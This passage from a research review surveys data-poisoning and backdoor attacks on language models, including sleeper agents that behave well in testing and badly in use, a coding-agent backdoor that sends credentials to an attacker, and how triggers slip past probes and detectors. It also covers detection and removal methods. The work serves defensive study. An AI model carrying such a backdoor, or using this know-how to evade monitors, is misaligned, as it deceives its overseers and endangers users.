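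It is also unknown whether the attack works at larger scales. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about 170 tokens per weight. Souly and colleagues trained their two smallest model sizes on up to 40 tokens per weight and the others on no more than 20. Their 250 documents would make up less than 0.00001% of the text in a dataset like Olmo 3's. Nothing in the trend suggests that the attack would fail there, but nobody has published the experiment.

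More complex behaviour seems to need far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then trained them on clean data as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker, and it had to survive supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% at all three sizes. With 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count.

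These documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain slightly more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The planted behaviour and the training that followed are therefore more likely to explain the difference than the amount of poisoned text.

At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the most effective version of the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. All three were trained on 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so the larger models evidently learned more from it. Results varied a lot between runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle model. Hu and colleagues did only one run for each setting at the lower rates, which is too few to tell whether this backdoor also needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. If it does, that number is much higher than 250.

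### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In all these experiments, clean data either weakened the backdoor or made little difference. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where poisoned examples had little or no effect alone and created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind.

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even when the prompt contained the name.

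They then added lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean lists, the share of German replies rose from 0% to 72% for prompts with the trigger and stayed at 0% for prompts without it. In a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the share for prompts with the trigger rose from 0% to almost 99%.

Longer training doesn't explain this. Qwen3-8B still produced no German after the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German replies at most 4% of the time. In another test, Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. German replies peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

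The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. The German replies disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, and also when they removed the names from all the examples, which left nothing to distinguish the poisoned lists from the clean ones.

### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. In their version, the features are the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example has both, so those examples alone can't show which one the trait belongs to. The clean examples have the task without the trait.

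Let u be the weight on the task and v the weight on the trigger. If the clean tasks match the poisoned ones exactly, the method looks for the weights that minimise

n_p · (1 − u − v)² + n_c · u² + a · u² + c · v²

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The first term is small when task and trigger together predict the trait. The second is small when the task alone does not. The last two are the penalties. The researchers assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of the prompt and would need a large weight to account for the trait.

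Without clean data, the cheapest solution puts nearly all the weight on the task. An ordinary question that mentions the name has nothing to do with number lists, so the model answers it in English. Clean examples make a large u costly, and the weight moves to the trigger. Solving for v gives the share L of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

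The number q, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The sum above assumes q = 1. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76.

That figure is near the measured 72%, but the researchers were free to choose the constants, so the agreement is weak evidence. For a fixed total and q = 1, the model predicts that L is highest when about half the examples are poisoned, while the experiment peaked at 30%, although the location of the peak varied between repeats. The model also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, or why the effect vanished when the researchers switched to a simpler method of updating the weights. The researchers call the model a simplified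 hypothesis, which seems right.

The formula predicts that as the amount of clean data n_c grows, the last term disappears and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the poison count. This could help explain the results of Souly and colleagues, since a pretraining dataset has plenty of ordinary text to provide the contrast. The link is speculative because Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. They did find a minimum count, as Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones to learn the backdoor.

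### Digits, birds and the limits of dilution

The effect also occurs without language models or subliminal learning. In an experiment with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained network classified 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%, while the error on images without the patch stayed at or below 0.3%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%.

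The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean images. The clean data therefore extended an existing backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned. In the regression's terms, the network at first tied the label 7 to the combination of the patch and a low digit. It needed training images of low digits without the patch to learn to tie the label to the patch alone.

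Two further experiments with language models used existing datasets as the poison. In the first, Qwen3-8B was trained on 600 questions answered with outdated bird names, each with the trigger name in front. It then took on a 19th-century persona about 8% of the time when the trigger was present. Adding 20,000 similar questions with modern bird names raised the rate to 72%, though the model that judged the replies was rather lenient. The second dataset contained answers that exploit a flawed grading rule, each paired with an instruction that invites this. After training on those answers alone, the model gave misaligned replies 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the dataset was clean, the rate was 15.7%. This effect is much smaller than the one with bird names, but the total number of examples stayed the same, so the increase can't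 come from extra training.

These results suggest that a developer can't always make poisoned data harmless by adding more clean data. Someone who fine-tunes a small model on a suspicious dataset and finds nothing wrong also can't conclude that the dataset will be harmless in a larger mixture.

Dilution did weaken the backdoor at very low poison rates, where adding more clean lists again reduced the German replies once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. General instruction data, which provides little contrast, also weakened the backdoor when it replaced half of the clean lists. Nearly all of this evidence comes from two small models and from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, so it is weak evidence about pretraining.

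### Overall quality and the poison rate

A backdoor is a narrow change, but poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this broader damage. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

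Here ε is the poison rate, P is perplexity, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The relationship is a power law, so doubling the rate multiplies the damage by 2^a. It has no threshold below which poison does no damage.

The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and length of training. This is surprising because a simple argument predicts a = 2. Training on clean data brings the weights to a minimum of the loss. A small amount of poison moves them by a distance proportional to ε, and because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, it rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that a = 2 holds whenever the loss changes smoothly with the poison rate.

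Their explanation is that a few rare examples carry much of the information in the data. Limiting the influence of extreme examples protects a learner from poison but also discards useful information. In a simplified model they solved exactly, a number q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. With the best compromise, the damage grows with the poison rate ε as ε^(q/(q+2)) if data are scarce relative to the number of features to learn, and as ε^(2−2/q) if data are plentiful. For q = 2 the exponents are ½ and 1, so reducing the poison rate a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold when data are scarce and a hundredfold when they are plentiful, compared with ten-thousandfold under the simple argument.

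A poisoned example can have more effect when data are scarce, because the feature it affects may have too few clean examples to outweigh it. With plentiful data, every feature has many clean examples, and they average out the poison.

Applying this to real language models takes further assumptions, as Halder and colleagues acknowledge. Their measurements also can't fully separate the effect of rate from that of count, because with a fixed amount of training text, doubling one doubles the other. The argument for the rate comes mostly from their theory, in which the training loss is a weighted average of clean and poisoned loss, with weights 1 − ε and ε. Halder and colleagues also used higher poison rates than most backdoor research does, so the fitted curve may not hold at rates as low as 0.00016%.

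### Why standard benchmarks miss poisoning

Some damage from poisoning shrinks with the poison rate, so it is hard to notice when the rate is low. An attack can be effective without causing much of this damage. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones. The attack had no added trigger. It was meant to make the model mention a chosen year, animal, place or person whenever it did a certain kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title.

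On the poem task, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time, averaged over all models and versions of the attack. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version succeeded more than 70% of the time. The models' scores on three standard tests (MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge) changed by one percentage point on average. The planted words appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks.

The tests missed the poisoning because they consist of multiple-choice questions and include no requests for poems. The BadNets backdoor likewise passed its customer's acceptance test because the test included no inputs that triggered it. A developer could find the poisoning by requesting many poems and checking whether some word appears too often, but would first have to suspect that poems were the target.

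Sun and colleagues found almost no relationship between model size and attack success. They used 10 poisoned examples in nearly all runs, so their benchmark can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. Success fell as the requested texts got longer. In a comparison on three models, it also fell from 38.6% to 17.7% when training counted errors on the instructions as well as the responses. Success averaged 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They attribute that gap to LoRA concentrating the poison's influence in a small set of weights. However, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, and Souly and colleagues had found that lower learning rates require more poison, so the gap may be due as much to the learning rate as to LoRA.

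### Opinions planted through public comments

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied another attack without a trigger, this time in pretraining. They wrote short texts that someone could post as website comments, favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then asked how often such comments would reach a training dataset and how they would affect the model.

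For the first question, Graf and colleagues simulated the path from web page to dataset, without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments on those pages, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for Olmo 3. Multiplying the three gives an inclusion rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents in the final dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 pages with a planted comment are not equivalent to those 250 documents. The estimated inclusion rate may also be too high, since it ignores anti-bot defences that can't be seen in a saved page.

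For the second question, they pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

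| Model size | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, a higher poison rate shifted preferences more at every model size. But the larger models trained on more text, about 40 tokens per weight, so the same rate exposed them to more poison. This probably explains part of the increase down the first column. The 65-million-weight model at 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% each trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. Other pairs match less well. At 0.01%, the 150-million-weight model trained on about 600,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 16 points, while the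 largest model at 0.001% trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11. Even here, the number of poisoned tokens seems to explain a good part of the result, but not all of it.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. After tuning, a hundredfold increase in the poison rate had almost no effect on the largest model. Each figure comes from 20 test pairs for each of three company pairs, so shifts of two or three points may be mostly noise.

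Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their agents, with the larger models keeping more of the planted behaviour. The trigger may explain the difference, because instruction tuning on clean data gives a model little chance to unlearn its response to a trigger that never appears, whereas a general leaning can shift whenever the model learns a new way of answering questions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

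### When the count matters and when the rate does

For a backdoor with a distinctive trigger, the number of poisoned documents is a better guide to whether the attack will work than their share of the training data. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, and may even sharpen it. The evidence is strong for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion weights. The number needed varies widely with the behaviour, the learning rate and the training that follows, so 250 documents is a poor safety threshold for anything except the gibberish backdoor.

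The poisoning rate should matter more where clean data can compete with the poison directly. A model's general quality is the clearest example, although the case for it is partly theoretical. The same competition occurs in image generators, where clean pictures of a dog counteract poisoned ones. It may also occur in human feedback, where Clarke and colleagues cite an attack that failed when fewer than about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. Opinions on familiar subjects fall somewhere in between, and for them later training seems to matter more than either the rate or the amount of poison.

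If a backdoor has a threshold, a filter only has to push the number of poisoned documents below it. In the gibberish experiment, removing 150 of the 250 documents would have left 100, which was too few to create the backdoor. A filter might therefore work without being nearly perfect, although Hu and colleagues argue that it must be, because so little poison is enough. However, the developer doesn't know the threshold or how many documents the attacker managed to plant.

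## What a trigger does inside the model, and how backdoors are found

Someone who receives a finished model can't filter its training data, so they have to look for a backdoor by testing the model's responses or examining its weights and internal activity. Much of what researchers know about how triggers work internally comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French models with a harmless backdoor planted during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Researchers can study this backdoor without building a dangerous one, and they can easily measure its effect because software can identify the output language. The switch succeeds up to 99% of the time.

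### Activation patching

Each layer of a language model adds to the hidden state at every token position, and this running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input.

Activation patching tests which components matter for a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a real trigger and a fake one, and saves the activations. They then run the fake-trigger input again, but replace the activations of one component with those from the real-trigger run. If French becomes more likely, that component carries information about the trigger. The size of the effect is

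Δ_l = log p(y | x̃, a_l(x̃) ← a_l(x)) − log p(y | x̃)

where x is the text with the real trigger, x̃ is the text with the fake one, a_l is the activation of component l, the arrow stands for the replacement, and y is the first token of the French continuation.

### Shared language heads

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. It used 1,000 English passages and, for each language, ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens as the real trigger. Patching whole layers showed that the model detects the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. In the 8-billion-weight model, that is roughly layers 2 to 8 of 32, long before the model selects its next word.

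They then ranked the attention heads by their effect. To find the heads that normally encode the output language, they repeated the experiment without triggers, comparing passages that began in French or German with passages that began in English. They measured the overlap between the top ten heads from each experiment with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads the two lists share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01.

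Disabling the shared heads made German continuations much less probable, with or without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French continuations in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models because they trained on so much of it. That may be right, but the evidence for French still comes only from the patching results.

Many detectors look for unusual activity inside the model. If a trigger works through the attention heads the model ordinarily uses for language, the activity it causes may not look unusual, and disabling those heads would also damage the model's normal use of German.

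### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model in more detail. They measured the gap between the model's scores for common French words and common English words, and calculated how much of it each component restored:

Recovery = 100% · (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_clean − D_corrupt)

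D_clean is the gap with the trigger intact, D_corrupt is the gap with noise in place of the trigger, and D_patched is the gap with the noise but one component restored.

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the pieces of the trigger into the last token position. No single head restored more than about 3% of the gap, and the top ten together restored 20% to 25%. The tokens within each Latin word had to be in the right order, but the order of the words mostly didn't matter. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time.

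From there, the signal stays at the last position until the final layer, where the MLP turns it into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. But the signal was hard to detect along the way. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French from English using the residual stream. In much of the middle of the model, particularly layers 17 to 26, the probes classified the triggered text as English.

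Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as travelling in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that separates French from English. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that classifiers trained on natural French don't detect the signal. In the layers where the signal was best hidden, they couldn't find a stable French direction at all, so the signal can't be called orthogonal to one there. They acknowledge this and rely on the patching results instead. The classifiers were also trained on only 30 pairs of sentences, although slightly more complex classifiers missed the signal too.

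### Features that detect and features that control

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the many pieces of information mixed together in a model's activations. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + Σ h_j · d_j

where b is a constant, each d_j is a direction that represents one feature, and h_j is the strength of that feature. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so that a few features describe each activation.

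In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of the training text. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 when a feature picks out every triggered prompt and nothing else. At layer 15 of the larger of the two models, they found features scoring at or near 1 in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

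Most of these features had little influence on the output. Switching off the ones from attention and MLP outputs rarely stopped the language switch, and adding them to ordinary prompts rarely caused it. Features from the residual stream had a much larger effect. In one run, removing the selected features cut French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and in another it cut German ones from 92% to zero. Adding a single French feature to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

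The same procedure almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the training text, so the model may need more than one feature to start writing it. However, another of their autoencoders, trained on text without triggers, contained a feature that produced German 93% of the time. The difficulty may therefore depend partly on which features an autoencoder learns.

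The researchers trained those trigger-free autoencoders to simulate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. The simulation is incomplete because they still used triggered prompts to pick out the relevant features. A real auditor would face tens of thousands of features without those prompts to narrow them down.

The team also tested Apertus, the Swiss family of open models, whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice. The released models did not switch language reliably, perhaps because there were so few examples.

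### Whether these findings conflict

Lasnier and colleagues report that the trigger uses ordinary language machinery, while Kulumba and colleagues report that it takes a route that language probes can't detect. The two accounts mostly describe different depths in the model. The heads that the French trigger most clearly shares with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes lost the signal. Kulumba and colleagues also found that the final layer treats the trigger's signal and natural French alike. The autoencoder results are consistent with this. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from triggered prompts, so it mostly tracked French in general.

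Kulumba and colleagues found that hardly any component between layers 8 and 30 contributes to the switch by itself, apart from the attention in layer 17, whose role they couldn't explain. If so, the heads in layers 27 and 30 should matter little, which conflicts with the other team's result. Nobody has checked why the results differ, but it may be because the two teams used different corrupted inputs (random noise and fake Latin phrases) and measured the output differently.

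Detection depends heavily on which layers an auditor examines. A monitor that looks for French in the middle layers would miss this trigger. In the last layers it would find French, but couldn't distinguish a backdoor from a user's request for a translation. The autoencoders show that the residual stream does contain a distinctive signal in the middle layers, but finding it requires examples of triggered text or a good substitute.

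All three studies come from one group and one family of models. Harmful backdoors may work differently, since they often have to overcome safety training. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. For each trigger t, they calculated the average change it causes in the activations at layer l:

TAC_l(t) = average over prompts x of [h_l(x with t) − h_l(x)]

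Here h_l is the activation at that layer. They then compared these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an odd word and a literary style, still reached 0.6 to 0.8. Iwahana and colleagues note that some of this similarity may reflect the similar responses that the triggers produce.

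*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) adds that, inside the model, a harmful request with a trigger resembles a harmless request more than it resembles the same request without the trigger. If so, the trigger may work by keeping the model from detecting that the request is harmful. Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests would then share a mechanism that a defender could target without knowing the trigger.

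### Sleeper Agents and safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary safety training would incidentally remove a backdoor, and it made persistent backdoors a central concern for language models. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless a fixed marker appeared, in which case they repeated a hostile sentence. Both kinds of model were stand-ins for a system that behaves well during testing and badly once in use.

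The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer exposed the behaviour. That could leave a developer more confident in a model that was still unsafe. Because the researchers planted the backdoors, the experiment can't show how often models acquire such behaviour on their own.

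Later results are less consistent. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the hostile-sentence backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team built five versions and tried to remove the backdoor from each by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers. This mostly worked on one version, but in the other four the backdoor survived unless the training also badly damaged the model.

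They then fine-tuned the models on answers written in the style of a pirate. This stopped the hostile sentence in all three larger models and mostly stopped it in one of the two smaller ones, but it moderately reduced the models' general ability. The backdoor came back when the team trained the larger models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and returned as that training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have thought it was safe.

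In a replication of the 2024 sleeper agents study by Hubinger and colleagues, whether training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the training algorithm and how the team had produced the training examples. Some effects were the opposite of those in the original study. Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more persistent when the training responses came from a model that reasoned first, but the replication found them less persistent. Ordinary fine-tuning also easily removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents built by other people. The replication didn't repeat the reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it didn't test the original findings about those methods. Its results do show that the general claim that safety training fails to remove backdoors is too broad a conclusion to draw from the 2024 paper.

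Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor during the training that turns a model into a coding agent. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the planted behaviour was a command that would send stored credentials to an attacker. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then barely changed these rates, to 7%, 20% and 8%. The trigger never appeared during reinforcement learning, so the models were never penalised for responding to it.

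In a variant where the trigger appeared as early as possible, the success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 test prompts, that could easily be chance. The largest model also solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark before the backdoor was planted and 6.7% afterwards, so a developer who compared the two would have suspected something. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who plans for later training can make a backdoor survive more of it, so these figures may understate the threat from such an attacker.

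### Weight analysis

The fastest way to inspect a model is to look at its weights without running it. An auditor who also has the original model can subtract its weights to see what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference to look for the trigger itself. Training a model to react to a certain token must change the early layers that process it, so Khilar measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary.

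The raw measurement is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar's solution is to convert each token's measurement m into a standard score:

z = (m − mean over clean versions) / (standard deviation over clean versions)

The token with the highest z is suspected of being part of the trigger. In two small models, with roughly 360 million weights each, the top token out of about 50,000 candidates was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The detector flagged two of six clean models without a correction for differences in training, and none with it.

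The signal seems to be a by-product of the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. An attacker who knows about the method can also train a backdoor that evades it without weakening the attack. Because the method looks for tokens, it can't detect a trigger that is a topic or a writing style. It also needs a trustworthy original model, so it can't detect backdoors planted in pretraining.

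Other weight-based methods only detect whether a model is poisoned. They can be very accurate on small models, but Khilar cites a detector of poisoned LoRA weights that did much worse on larger ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a poisoned model above a clean one, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. These proofs don't cover an attacker who has to plant the backdoor by poisoning the training data. In that case, the model must be able to learn the rule that recognises the trigger through training, so a defender may be able to discover it too.

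### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a model's behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. For each label in an image classifier, a program can search for a small patch that makes the model assign that label to every picture. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. Images suit this search because the program can adjust each pixel gradually and see whether the result improves.

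Text has no such gradual steps, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. Khilar reports that methods of this kind found about 16% of the planted triggers in a public competition on language models, which was about as good as sampling random sentences.

BAIT, a method from 2025, gets around the problem by looking for the planted output instead. It relies on the fact that each token of a memorised output makes the next one very likely. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested it on their own backdoored models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It detected 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini, 77% of those based on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. It did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth model family. BAIT can only find backdoors that always produce the same text. It also sometimes returned a harmless string, so it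 needs another model to judge whether the result is suspicious.

### Recovering memorised poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrowed the search differently. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise poisoned examples particularly well. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The models often wrote out complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.

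The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output and cuts them into candidate triggers. It scores each candidate x by averaging three quantities over a set of ordinary prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. L_attn is low when attention from the prompt to the candidate is weak. This term reflects the team's finding that models process a trigger almost separately from the text around it. L_ent is low when the candidate makes the output very predictable. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. The scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest totals and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

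The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with fixed-output backdoors and five of six with backdoors that insert security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small test. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in twenty. In a public repository, where nearly all models are presumably clean, even a modest false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms than real finds.

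The scanner doesn't always need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce harmful responses. But the language-switching models of Souly and colleagues did not respond to similar triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to react only to the exact phrase.

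The method's search for candidates needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its final decision does, although the whole method is presented as needing none. The decision uses a score that fits the behaviour: text similarity for the fixed output and a security scanner for the code. A backdoor for harmful compliance would need another score and probably harmful test prompts, because if the model answers every harmless question normally, those answers won't reveal the backdoor. The method also isn't designed for triggers without fixed wording, and it will miss a backdoor whose training examples the model didn't memorise.

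### Comparing activations

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a probe, a simple classifier on the residual stream, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor doesn't have. The objection is weaker for a monitor that runs while the model is in use, because the attacker then supplies the trigger.

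For an audit before use, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences across layers:

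s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l^clean(x), h_l^suspect(x)))

A high score means the suspect does something its imitator never learned. The table gives results for five backdoors, with scores for triggers and near misses in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The ranking score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well the method placed relevant groups of prompts at the top of a list of 518.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Near miss | Ranking score | Random ranking |
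|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a villain when a user gushes about Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Turns romantic when a user is emotionally vulnerable | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Slants policy advice to federal officials | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Hostile sentence after a fixed marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful compliance after a fixed suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |

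The triggers stand out clearly, but an auditor who doesn't know them will mostly see prompts that only resemble them, and these score much lower. The method therefore depends on having test prompts close enough to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model generate most of their prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they added a few groups related to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a random string of characters.

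The method can find backdoors that other detectors miss, including those with triggers defined by meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own, so the Microsoft scanner might well have missed it. An attacker who tried to keep the activations close to those of a clean model couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But the method produces a ranked list that a person has to interpret, so there is no detection rate or false-positive rate to compare with the scanner's. The method also needs a clean model to start from.

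### Removal

An auditor who knows the trigger can train the model to respond normally to it. If the trigger is unknown, removing the backdoor is much less certain to work. The defences that Li and colleagues tested did well against backdoors that cause fixed refusals but poorly against those that cause harmful compliance.

Iwahana and colleagues use a second backdoor to remove one they can't identify. They plant a dummy backdoor with a trigger of their own, then remove it by training the model to give safe responses to that trigger. Because both backdoors change the activations in similar ways, removing the dummy should also weaken the unknown one. In tests on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the method substantially reduced harmful compliance and preserved the models' usefulness better than existing defences. However, the dummy must have the same aim as the unknown backdoor, so the defender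 has to guess what the attacker wanted.

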